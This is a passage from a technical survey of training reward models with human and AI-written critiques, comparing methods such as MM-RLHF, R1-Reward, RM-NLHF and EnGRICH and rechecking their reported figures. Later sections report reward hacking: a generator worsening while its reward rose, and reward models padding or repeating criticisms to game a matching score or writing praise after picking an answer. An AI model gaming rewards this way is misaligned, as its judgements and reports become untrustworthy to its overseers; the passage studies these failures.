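An annotator can also make the revision, as the designers did when they edited screens, and this can be quick for text answers about images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct hallucinations, statements that the image doesn't support. If an answer described two people in an empty room, the annotator would delete the mention of them and leave the other sentences alone. The researchers collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, most often about objects, positions or numbers.

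Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two separate answers differ in all three, but a corrected answer keeps most of the original wording, so it differs from the original mainly in the behaviour people want.

They trained the generator directly on these pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation. The standard method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, giving each the same weight. Yu and colleagues gave extra weight to corrected tokens:

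log π(*y*|*x*) = (1/*N*) [Σ_unchanged log *p* + γ Σ_corrected log *p*].

Here *x* is the image and question, *y* is the answer, *p* is the probability of each token given *x* and the tokens before it, and γ is 5. *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. In an answer of 60 tokens with 5 corrected, the corrected tokens get 31% of the weight instead of the 8% they would get with equal weights. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) also argues for finer feedback, because hallucinations are often a small part of an otherwise accurate answer, and a single reward for the whole answer is a poor guide to which parts to change.

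On a test of 146 questions, human judges found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original generator's answers and 55.5% of the trained generator's. The headline reduction of 34.8% is a relative figure for hallucinated objects alone. About half of the improvement came from fine-tuning on an existing set of human-labelled questions and answers, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without the corrections. Ordinary direct preference optimisation on the same corrections reached 57.5%, so the extra weight made a difference of only about three answers.

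Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 binary choices about hallucination from another project. About 200 corrections reduced hallucinations as much as the 2,200 choices did. This is some of the most direct evidence that corrections are more efficient, but the two datasets differed in more than the type of feedback. The corrections were made to answers from the generator being trained, whereas the choices were collected for a different model.

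That difference could matter a great deal. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation relies heavily on on-policy data, or answers the generator is likely to produce itself. An expert's correction may not be on-policy, even if the original answer is. The researchers therefore adjusted the generator to make both versions on-policy before training it on the preference. With 4,800 examples, their method did better on hallucination tests than rival methods that typically needed more than 10,000.

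Corrections are harder to collect for images than for text. An annotator can quickly delete two imaginary people from a sentence, but most annotators couldn't redraw the handle of a cup. Even professional designers working on editable screens needed almost three and a half minutes per edit. A model will therefore have to revise most visual output, and annotators will have to write comments it can use.

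### Critiques that people like and critiques that help

The comments people like best may not lead to the best revisions. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, using model-written critiques of text outputs that included conversations, summaries, mathematics and code.

The researchers defined a critique's utility as the probability that a revision based on it is better than the original. To estimate this, they had a model write five revisions from each critique. A judge model compared each revision with the original twice, in both orders, and scored the revision 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A critique whose revisions won seven of the ten comparisons, tied one and lost two would have a utility of 0.75.

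They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write critiques with high utility, and another to write critiques that a judge model preferred in direct comparisons. People then compared critiques of 200 answers, and the revisions that a small Llama 2 model made using those critiques. The table shows the utility-trained version's win percentage minus its loss percentage against each rival.

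| Rival model writing the critiques | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| Same model trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

Training on preferred critiques produced critiques that people liked much better than those of the other two rivals to the version trained for utility. But the revisions based on them fell about as far short of that version's revisions as the other two rivals' did. The critiques tended to be thorough but vague about what to do, and some were wrong. The version trained for utility more often gave steps that the revising model could follow. The designers' comments on interfaces show a similar contrast. "Poor information hierarchy" may be more perceptive than "make this text larger", but it is harder to act on.

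A larger test, with GPT-4 as the judge, shows that an appealing critique can add little. Models that revised their answers with no critique scored 72.6% against the originals. With critiques from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score was 75.8% before training, 72.9% after training on preferred critiques and 84.3% after training for utility. Training on preferred critiques didn't lower the score for any of the other four models tested, and it raised one by about 10 points, but training for utility did better every time. Stronger revising models also benefited more from the critiques. But when the largest one revised its own answers, critiques from the models trained on preferred critiques led to worse results than no critique.

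## Training a reward model to write a critique before it scores

Developers can train a critique-based reward model directly on people's comments, without first turning them into preference pairs. The model learns to write critiques like the ones people wrote, then scores each output with its own critique as input. *MM-RLHF* used this design for text answers to questions about images and videos.

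### From an annotator's note to a score

More than 50 annotators spent two months on answers to about 30,000 questions. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, noted their reasons, then ranked all the answers to the question. Annotators wrote a correct answer if all the answers were equally bad, and put deliberate mistakes into a copy of one if all were equally good. This produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs, but questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each.

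Suppose the question asks what is on the table in a photograph of a red cup and a blue book. One answer is "a red cup and a blue book" and the other is "a blue cup and a red book". The annotator ranks the first answer higher and writes "colours swapped" beside the second. GPT-4o, under instructions not to add new criticisms, then expands the note into something like "The answer names both objects but swaps their colours." The expanded note is the reference critique, and training uses it in two ways.

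The first is to teach the backbone to write critiques. For a question and image *x*, an answer *y* and a reference critique with tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ log *p*(*c*ₜ | *x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁).

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model. It falls as the model assigns higher probability to each token of the reference critique. Winning and losing answers both have critiques, so the model trains on praise as well as criticism.

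The second use is to train the scoring layer. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques added:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w, *c*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l, *c*_l)),

where *w* marks the preferred answer and *l* the other one. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. When the finished model scores a new answer, it first writes a critique one token at a time, and the scoring layer then reads that critique. This takes much longer than a scalar model's single pass through the network.

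### Reference critiques in training, the model's own in use

The scoring layer is trained only on reference critiques, which is called teacher forcing. The developers chose this because the model's own critiques are poor early in training and would make the scoring layer's task noisy. In use there are no reference critiques, so the scoring layer has to rely on the model's own critiques, which it wasn't trained on.

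Suppose a scoring layer could learn to pick the better answer 75% of the time from the image and answers alone, but is trained on reference critiques that always make the better answer obvious. Reading the critique is enough to bring the loss close to zero, so training does little to develop the layer's ability to judge from the image and answers. If the model's own critiques then point to the better answer only 70% of the time, the reward model will be right about 70% of the time, which is worse than it could have done without critiques. A scoring layer trained on the model's own critiques could have learned how much to rely on them.

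The reference critiques are also unusually easy to read, because their writers had to justify a ranking. A model's critique of the answer with the swapped colours might be vague ("mostly accurate, with minor issues") or confidently wrong ("correctly identifies both colours"). The scoring layer has not been trained to discount either kind of critique.

One result in *MM-RLHF* fits this account. The developers had the model write several critiques of each answer and averaged the scores, a method that had helped in research on text-only models. Here it lowered accuracy, which they attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques.

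### How much the critiques helped

To measure the effect of critiques, the developers trained the reward model with and without them and tested each version on 170 pairs of answers. They report pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure, the share of questions for which the model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

| Critiques | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
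| Annotators' notes | 79% | 57% |
| Notes expanded by GPT-4o | 85% | 67% |
| Expanded notes in training, human critiques supplied in the test | 93% | 87% |

On the stricter measure, the annotators' notes added 7 points (5 according to the paper's text) and the expanded notes added 17. But the published percentages imply that the test had only 46 questions, so a gain of 7 points is three questions.

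Even those three questions are doubtful, because the category results for the model without critiques add up to 26 questions out of 46, or 57%, while its overall score is given as 50%. For all the other models in the comparison, the category results match the overall score. If the category results are right, the annotators' short notes added nothing on this measure, and the expanded notes added about 11 points. That would agree with the developers' remark that training directly on the short notes made no significant difference.

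Most of the benefit came from two categories. With expanded notes, pairwise accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on questions with long answers and from 70% to 92% on questions about videos. Accuracy fell from 79% to 71% on short answers and from 69% to 66% on safety. A critique that works through an answer may be more useful when the answer is long, because a long answer has more places for a mistake.

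A human critique such as "wrong, the cup is red" practically reveals the ranking, and its writer had already ranked the answers, so the last row of the table does not estimate what the reward model could achieve with better training. Supplying human critiques also removes the mismatch between training and use, so the 20-point gap between the last two rows combines several effects. Safety was the exception, because even with human critiques the model ranked every pair correctly for only one of what appear to be six safety questions. Better critiques alone would not have fixed its scoring there.

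### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

*R1-Reward* avoids the mismatch by training on text the reward model wrote itself. This generative reward model reads a question and two answers, writes an analysis comparing them, and ends with "1" or "2".

The developers started with 200,000 pairs of text answers, about half of them from MM-RLHF. GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the human verdict, and the developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter backbone on the results. They then used reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had failed all three. In this stage, the model writes its own analysis and receives a reward for it.

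At first the reward depended on the verdict and the format. The model sometimes argued that the second answer was better and then chose the first. If the first answer was the human choice, training reinforced the contradiction, and the analysis could drift away from the verdict. The developers therefore had another model check whether the two agreed, and set the reward to

verdict × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

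where each term is 1 or 0. In the right format, a correct verdict that follows from the analysis earns 2, a correct verdict that contradicts it earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns 0.5 whether or not it is consistent. Multiplying the first two terms stops the model from earning extra reward by arguing consistently for the wrong answer.

This is still mostly an outcome reward, since a critique with bad reasons can still get the full 2 points if its verdict is right. *ReasonEdit* (2026) trains a separate model on human judgements to score critiques of edited images for logic, accuracy and usefulness.

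Training was also unstable. The algorithm rescales each reward by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so once the model is nearly always right, a rare mistake gets an extreme value. If 255 verdicts in a batch earn 1 and one earns 0, the 0 becomes about −16, large enough to disrupt the whole model. The developers ignored any value more than three standard deviations from the average, but the model then learns nothing from those mistakes. They also limited the effect of sudden changes in token probabilities.

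On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of text answers about images, the model scored 64.8% after fine-tuning alone and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. Without the limit on outlying rewards, it reached 69.0%, and training with the standard algorithm crashed. Taking a majority vote over 15 analyses of each pair raised the score to 76.5%. Repeated critiques failed in *MM-RLHF*, perhaps because one bad critique can shift an average score a long way, whereas a bad analysis gets only one vote.

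### Two comparisons on the same data

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained several types of reward model from the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the same 200,000 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and analyses for the models that needed them. The researchers tested the models on VL-RewardBench and on Multimodal RewardBench, which also uses text answers but covers more subjects, including coding and safety. The scores below are averages over each benchmark's categories.

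| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Critique-based | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| Generative, verdict only | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Generative with analysis, before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Generative with analysis, after reinforcement learning (*R1-Reward*) | 82.2% | 71.4% |

(The paper also gives combined scores for the two benchmarks: 70.0 for the scalar model, 60.4 for the critique-based model and 76.8 for R1-Reward. The second of these looks like an error, since the critique-based model's two scores average 63.4.)

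The critique-based model scored 12.8 points lower than the scalar model on VL-RewardBench. It nearly matched the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench, but only because of the safety category, where it scored 78.5% and the scalar model scored 42.9%. Without that category, the scalar model led 68.1% to 61.4%.

Writing an analysis didn't reliably help the generative models either. Before reinforcement learning, the version that wrote an analysis beat the verdict-only version by 3 points on one benchmark and lost by 9 on the other. Reinforcement learning then added 10 points on the first and 7 on the second. Much of R1-Reward's strength therefore seems to come from training to reach the right verdict, not just from writing an analysis. The generative models also see both answers at once, while the scalar and critique-based models score each answer separately.

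Zhang and colleagues attribute their critique-based model's poor result to the source of its critiques. The original MM-RLHF model learned from annotators' notes, which they consider better but hard to collect on a large scale, while theirs learned from critiques that GPT-4o wrote without such notes. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The original model scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 63.9%) but much lower on VL-RewardBench (51.0% against 62.8%). The two models also differ in their backbones and training pairs. Testing the explanation would require training the same model on human and GPT-4o critiques of the same answers, which nobody in these studies did.

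A stronger reason for caution is that *R1-Reward* had already reported nearly the same experiment and found the opposite order. These are the scores on VL-RewardBench, averaged over its three categories in both cases:

| Reward model | Result in *R1-Reward* | Result from Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Critique-based | 60.9% | 62.8% |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 71.4% |

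Both experiments used 200,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL backbone and a two-layer scoring network for the scalar model, but the scalar model's score differs by almost 22 points between them, while the critique-based model's barely changes. Zhang and colleagues tried seven designs for the scoring network, and the worst still scored 68.6% on the same average, so the exact design can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the training settings, such as the learning rate. The weak scalar model in the earlier experiment made critiques appear to help.

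The later experiment may instead be slightly biased toward the scalar model, because its 75.6% is the highest score among seven scoring networks that the researchers compared on VL-RewardBench itself. But even a plain single-layer network scored 70.3%, still clearly better than the critique-based model.

### More data, and use in training a generator

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the generative models did better on safety and coding because their backbones already contained knowledge of those subjects, and that a scalar model could catch up with suitable training data. They then trained a scalar model, BaseReward, on 2.8 million pairs, many of them text-only. Its accuracy on safety was 81.5%, compared with 42.9% for the earlier scalar model. On coding it reached only 50.3%, compared with 79.6% for R1-Reward. The researchers point to a lack of coding pairs in the data, so the results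 support their idea for safety but don't test it for coding.

They also used both reward models to train a generator, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. For each question, the generator wrote eight answers. The scalar model scored each answer once, but R1-Reward only compares pairs, so it had to write an analysis for each of the 56 ordered pairs. Waiting for these analyses took up a substantial part of the training time.

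The generator trained with the scalar model did better on seven of nine measures and slightly worse on the other two. On WildVision, a test of conversation about images, the win rate rose from 48.4% to 54.0% with the scalar model and to 51.4% with R1-Reward. The scalar model had learned from 14 times as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing an analysis. It shows, however, that a reward model without critiques can be quicker and at least as useful for training.

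### Is one critique worth 40 preference pairs?

In an earlier experiment on chatbots, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of critiques in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They had a language model write a short critique of each answer in 5,000 human-labelled pairs. The critic was given one answer at a time, without the label showing which one people had preferred. They then added each critique to the end of its answer and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. They repeated this with six critics and three backbones, and tested the results on RewardBench.

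With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, the 5,000 pairs gave a higher score than 200,000 pairs without critiques. Each pair with critiques was therefore worth roughly 40 ordinary pairs, or about 20 per critique, because each pair contains two critiques. The headline figure of roughly 40 ordinary pairs per high-quality critique doesn't account for this. The ratio also depends heavily on the critic. With critiques by Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 ordinary pairs, a ratio of 18 per pair. With the two next-best critics, the ratio was about 12 per pair.

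The larger problem is that GPT-4 Turbo critiqued the test answers as well as the training answers, and the reward model received each critique before scoring the answer. This removes the mismatch in MM-RLHF, because the reward model gets the same kind of critique in training and in use. But it also means that the estimate of 40 pairs is the value of both training with critiques and having a strong critic available for every future answer. A developer who wanted that accuracy while training a generator would have to pay for a critique of every output.

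Ye and colleagues tested whether the reward model's accuracy came entirely from the critic's judgement. They asked Command R+ to score the test answers itself, from 0 to 10, and it ranked only 7% of the reasoning pairs correctly. A 35-billion-parameter reward model given Command R+'s critiques ranked 81% correctly. The comparison favours the reward model, because ties counted as mistakes and a judge scoring in whole numbers will produce many of them. Asking Command R+ to write a critique before scoring raised its accuracy from 7% to 37%.

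The advantage of critiques also shrank as the number of preference pairs grew. With Command R+ as the critic, it was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and at around 200,000 the reward models with and without critiques performed about equally overall. Part of the advantage with fewer pairs may be due to how poorly the models without critiques performed. With 5,000 pairs and no critiques, the reward models built on the two base backbones scored only 20% and 25% on ordinary chat, well below chance.

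Critiques from a weak model could lower a reward model's accuracy. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 became less accurate on three of RewardBench's four categories when it read critiques by the chat version of the same model. Its accuracy on safety fell from 60% to 39%.

Critiques also tended to lower accuracy when the backbone was already good at judging answers. The third backbone, Command R, had learned from a large amount of preference data before the experiment. Adding critiques by any of the six models reduced its accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning. On reasoning, it scored 90% without critiques, 87% with GPT-4 Turbo's and 73% with Command R+'s. Trick questions were the only category where some models' critiques helped, and GPT-4 Turbo's raised accuracy there from 74% to 82%. Command R is more like the backbones developers would choose today than the two weaker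 ones are, so the estimate of 40 pairs is a poor guide to current practice.

### Scores with reasons for generated video

*VideoScore2* applies a similar idea to generated video. Fifteen annotators judged 27,168 videos from 22 generators on visual quality, fit to the prompt and physical plausibility. For each of the three, they gave a rating from 1 to 5 and a short comment, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude Sonnet 4 then received the comments and frames from the video, but not the ratings, and wrote a full rationale with its own three scores.

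The developers compared Claude's scores with the annotators' on 4,951 videos. The scores matched exactly 32% of the time and were within one point 84% of the time. Even with the frames, a short comment evidently leaves some doubt about the rating its writer had in mind.

When Claude's score differed from the human score by one point, the developers kept the human score. They averaged the two scores if the difference was two points, and had Claude try again if it was three or more. They discarded fewer than 10% of the videos after these attempts. GPT-5 mini then adjusted the wording of rationales to match the final scores, changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur", for example. Most rationales were 200 to 600 words long, so the reward model learned mainly from text that a person had prompted but not written, and some of its target scores were averages that included Claude's score.

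After fine-tuning on this data, the model was trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended only on its scores and not on the content of its rationale. The reward was 1 if all three scores matched the targets, smaller if one or more were off by a single point, and zero if any was off by more. As in R1-Reward, the model trained on its own text, and it wrote its scores as part of that text, so no scoring layer had to handle unfamiliar critiques.

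The finished model matched the human score exactly 44.4% of the time on 500 test videos, 5.9 points better than the best earlier model. On four outside benchmarks, its average was 4.3 points higher than that of the best competing model. The models it was compared with had different training data, so neither margin measures the effect of the written rationales. However, in the developers' own tests, fine-tuning with rationales before reinforcement learning gave better results.

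*RubricRM* (2026) makes the step from text to score easier to check for generated and edited images. The model writes a list of qualities with a weight for each, describes what each score level means, and scores both images. A fixed formula then adds up the weighted scores. The individual scores can still be wrong, and the choice of weights can decide the winner, as it can with annotators' ratings. But anyone can see and dispute the weights, which is impossible with a learned scoring layer.

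### Learning from critiques without writing them

The most informative experiment on visual output uses critiques only during training. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for edited images. Its single backbone feeds two output layers, one that scores images and one that writes critiques. The training loss weights ranking the images as people did at 0.3 and reproducing a critique at 0.7. In use, the model runs without the writing layer and scores an image in one pass, as a scalar model does.

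The mismatch in *MM-RLHF* can't occur in this design, because the scoring layer never reads a critique. Training the model to write critiques can help only by changing the backbone. For instance, to write that an edit changed the wrong object, the model needs an internal representation of the image that contains that fact, and the scoring layer can then use it.

GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 examples from an existing set of human preferences. Yang and colleagues then varied the text while keeping the images, the human labels and the reward model's architecture the same. They tested each version on EditReward-Bench and Multimodal RewardBench 2.

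| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the human score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to fit the human score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Critiques raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the first benchmark and 4.1 on the second. About half of each gain came from plain descriptions that don't judge quality, so some of the benefit comes from learning to look at the images more carefully. Shuffled critiques greatly reduced accuracy, so not just any extra text helps. Shuffled rationales were similarly harmful in Just and colleagues' experiments on text answers.

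Showing GPT-5 the human score before it wrote the critique added only about 1 point, and most of the gain remained when it saw only the images and the editing instruction. This matters because a critic that already knows the human judgment can invent reasons for it, which is a problem for all methods that infer explanations from existing choices.

The reward model also did more than copy GPT-5's judgments. Used as a judge, GPT-5 scored 75.5% on EditReward-Bench and 61.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, below even the version of the reward model trained on human choices without any text. The reward model seems to have gotten details about the images from the critiques and learned from the human choices how much those details matter.

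The improvement carried over to training a generator. Yang and colleagues used the reward models to train an image editor by reinforcement learning. With the reward model trained on choices alone, the editor's scores rose by 0.82 on GEdit-Bench and 0.23 on ImageEdit-Bench. With the full model, they rose by 1.00 and 0.50. With shuffled critiques, they rose by only 0.49 and 0.15.

This is better evidence for learning from critiques than the comparisons on text answers, because only the text changed, not the human choices, and the reward model had no help from a critic during the test. However, all the critiques came from GPT-5, so the experiment measures what a strong model's descriptions and judgements can add to 200,000 human choices. It doesn't show whether comments from the people who made those choices would have added more.

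## Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Human critiques can also be used to grade the critiques that a reward model writes. MM-RLHF trained its model to reproduce reference critiques token by token. The method described here instead gives a generative reward model a process reward, in addition to the usual outcome reward, if its critique makes the same points as a person's. Researchers adopted it because a model can easily earn the outcome reward by luck.

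### Lucky verdicts

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model judges the same pair several times, often eight, and writes a critique and a verdict each time. With an outcome reward alone, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then makes every token of the above-average attempts more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely. A bad critique that ends in the right verdict is therefore reinforced as much as a good one.

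In mathematics this rarely matters, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number. With only two options, luck is common. Suppose a model writes a sound critique with probability *s* and then always reaches the right verdict, but otherwise guesses. It is right with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals (1 + *s*)/2, and it is right despite an unsound critique with probability (1 − *s*)/2. The share of correct verdicts that have unsound critiques is therefore

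(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*).

If half of the critiques are sound, this share is one third.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured the share of a model's correct choices that came with unsound critiques, *f*. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared text answers and explained their preferences, and counted a critique as sound if its main points agreed with the human critique. Their results provide a check on the guessing formula, which implies that a model should choose correctly 1/(1 + *f*) of the time.

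| Model | Correct verdicts with unsound critiques | Accuracy implied by the formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 79% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 75% | 80% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 69% | 65% |

The formula comes within six percentage points each time, so guessing is a reasonable first approximation. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model chooses an answer about the French Revolution for its structure and rates both answers as factually correct. The person chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

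The measure can't distinguish a bad reason from a good one that the annotator left out, which may be why Claude was right more often than the formula implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked the critiques, including its own. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different reference, a single rationale that Gemini 3 Pro compiled from several annotators' reviews. With Gemini 3 Pro as the marker, the unsound share on HelpSteer3 was only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same for the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 40% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. The problem therefore seems to shrink as models improve, although its measured size depends on the reference and the marker.

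### Critiques after training on labels alone

An outcome reward still favours sound critiques, which earn 1, over guesses, which earn 0.5 on average. This advantage shrinks if the model finds a shortcut. For example, if the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer one earns 0.8 on average without checking either answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found signs of this. They had GPT-5 split HelpSteer3's human explanations into separate, concrete points, and another model counted how many points a reward model's reasons covered. Each reason could match only one point, so a single vague reason couldn't count for several.

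| Training | Human points covered, HelpSteer3 | Human points covered, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Labels only | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| Labels and human explanations | 37% | 25% | Under 0.1% |

After training on labels alone, the model often seemed to choose a response first and then write praise for it. Adding a reward for matching human explanations prevented this, but coverage improved mostly on HelpSteer3, the source of the training explanations. On creative writing, which had different annotators, coverage only returned to slightly above its starting level.

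Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the outcome and process rewards, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward. When they used the process reward alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. With both rewards, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks of text answers, compared with 76.8% when trained on labels alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84.6% and 80.3%.

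Training on labels sometimes makes critiques worse, but not always. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of unsound critiques on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 47% for a 14-billion-parameter model, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of unsound critiques fell slightly.

The paper also reports that unsound critiques may harm generator training. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy, but their unsound shares on HelpSteer3 were 40% and 59%. A generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability. With RRM-32B, the same generator got much worse while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. The two reward models differ in more than their critiques, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that unsound critiques were the cause.

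### Turning a human critique into a reward

The method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, called RM-NLHF, calculates the process reward in three steps:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the human critique and the reward model's critique and extracts the core arguments from each, leaving out minor complaints.
2. It matches the two lists. Precision, *P*, is the share of the reward model's arguments that match the person's, and recall, *R*, is the share of the person's arguments that the reward model found. These combine into a score called F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
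3. The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the person made two core arguments and the reward model made three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique receives no process reward. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and the critique receives the reward.

The combined reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
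- 1 + λ × (process reward) if the verdict is right,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The table shows how this changes training on one pair. It assumes eight attempts in the proportions that the guessing formula gives for *s* = 0.5, and a λ of 1.

| Attempts | Labels only: reward minus group average | Combined: reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with a sound critique and right verdict | +0.25 | +0.75 |
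| 2 with an unsound critique and right verdict | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 with an unsound critique and wrong verdict | −0.75 | −1.25 |

With the combined reward, training discourages the two lucky attempts instead of encouraging them. At a λ of 0.5, their reward would be exactly average, so they would have no effect.

The model gets no process reward when its verdict is wrong, however good its critique looks. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with unsound critiques, so rewarding those critiques would mostly reward errors in matching them to human ones.

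The evidence that the matching works is limited. The researchers checked it on 49 critiques they had labeled correct or incorrect by hand. GPT-5 mini's F1 score matched their labels on 42 of the 49 (86%), but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate from about 73% to 93%. The human critique clearly helped, since GPT-5 mini's judgments matched only 24 of the labels without one.

The reward model also learned to exploit the measure. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the model listed more and more criticisms to cover everything a person might have written, and its accuracy fell. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same criticism. They then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

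### Pairs without a human critique

Few preference datasets contain human critiques. RM-NLHF trained on about 164,000 pairs of text answers, of which 36,255, all from HelpSteer3, had a human critique. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward. MetaRM has the same backbone as the reward model, but with a scoring layer. It learns on the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict the combined reward from the question, both answers and the reward model's critique. On pairs without human critiques, the reward for a correct verdict is MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is larger.

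The reward model's critiques change during training, so a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. The developers therefore update MetaRM at every step on new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs before using it on critiques of the other pairs.

In one test, the researchers withheld the human critiques from half of HelpSteer3. When MetaRM supplied the missing process rewards, the reward model did about as well as it did with human critiques for every pair. When only half the pairs had a process reward, it did worse than a model trained on labels alone, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards. A developer with a few critiques may therefore lose accuracy by adding them to a large set of labels without filling in rewards for the rest.

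### What the process reward added

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the process reward, keeping everything else the same, and tested it on seven benchmarks of text answers. The average they report for the full method is wrong because it omits the last benchmark, where the model scored 55.2%.

| Training | Printed average | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
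| Full method | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| No process reward | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Process reward for wrong verdicts too | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without critiques | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The process reward therefore added about 2 points, not 3. It helped on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The correction also removes most of the apparent benefit of training MetaRM only on pairs with human critiques. The abstract that ICML lists for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives no scores, so the average can't be checked against it.

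The gain looks larger when the reward models are used to train a generator. The researchers used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps, then had four AI judges compare the results on difficult prompts. On average, the generator trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the label-only reward model won 39.4%. The margin varied by judge, from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro to less than 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The winning generator wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

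The critiques were also more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to rewrite answers, 87.2% of its programs passed a coding test, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from the label-only model.

The process reward slows training because GPT-5 mini has to compare critiques and MetaRM needs updating. If these tasks run while the reward model is writing its next critiques, a training step takes 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7-billion-parameter model (26% longer) and 766 instead of 655 for a 32-billion-parameter model (17% longer). These times don't include the cost of calling GPT-5 mini or collecting human critiques.

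### EnGRICH: a rubric learned from critiques

RM-NLHF reduces each comparison of critiques to a single number. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, keeps a list of the points a critique should make. It used 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with labels only.

A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a rubric, in this case a list of key points specific to that pair. A rubric generator then learns to write such a list from the question and the two answers alone, so it can also write one for pairs that nobody has commented on. A verifier checks the reward model's critique against the rubric and counts the key points it covers correctly (*m*), misses (*u*) and gets wrong (*e*). The process reward is

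2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

If a critique covers two of four key points, misses one and gets one wrong, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it missed the fourth point instead of getting it wrong, it would score 0.67. Claims outside the rubric don't affect the score, so a critique can contain invented complaints without directly losing process reward. As in RM-NLHF, only correct verdicts earn process reward.

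EnGRICH also uses the rubric when every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, because all the rewards are then equal and GRPO provides no training signal. It gives the reward model one of its failed critiques with the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the human label, and prompts it to try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one. After training, the reward model works without the rubric generator or the verifier.

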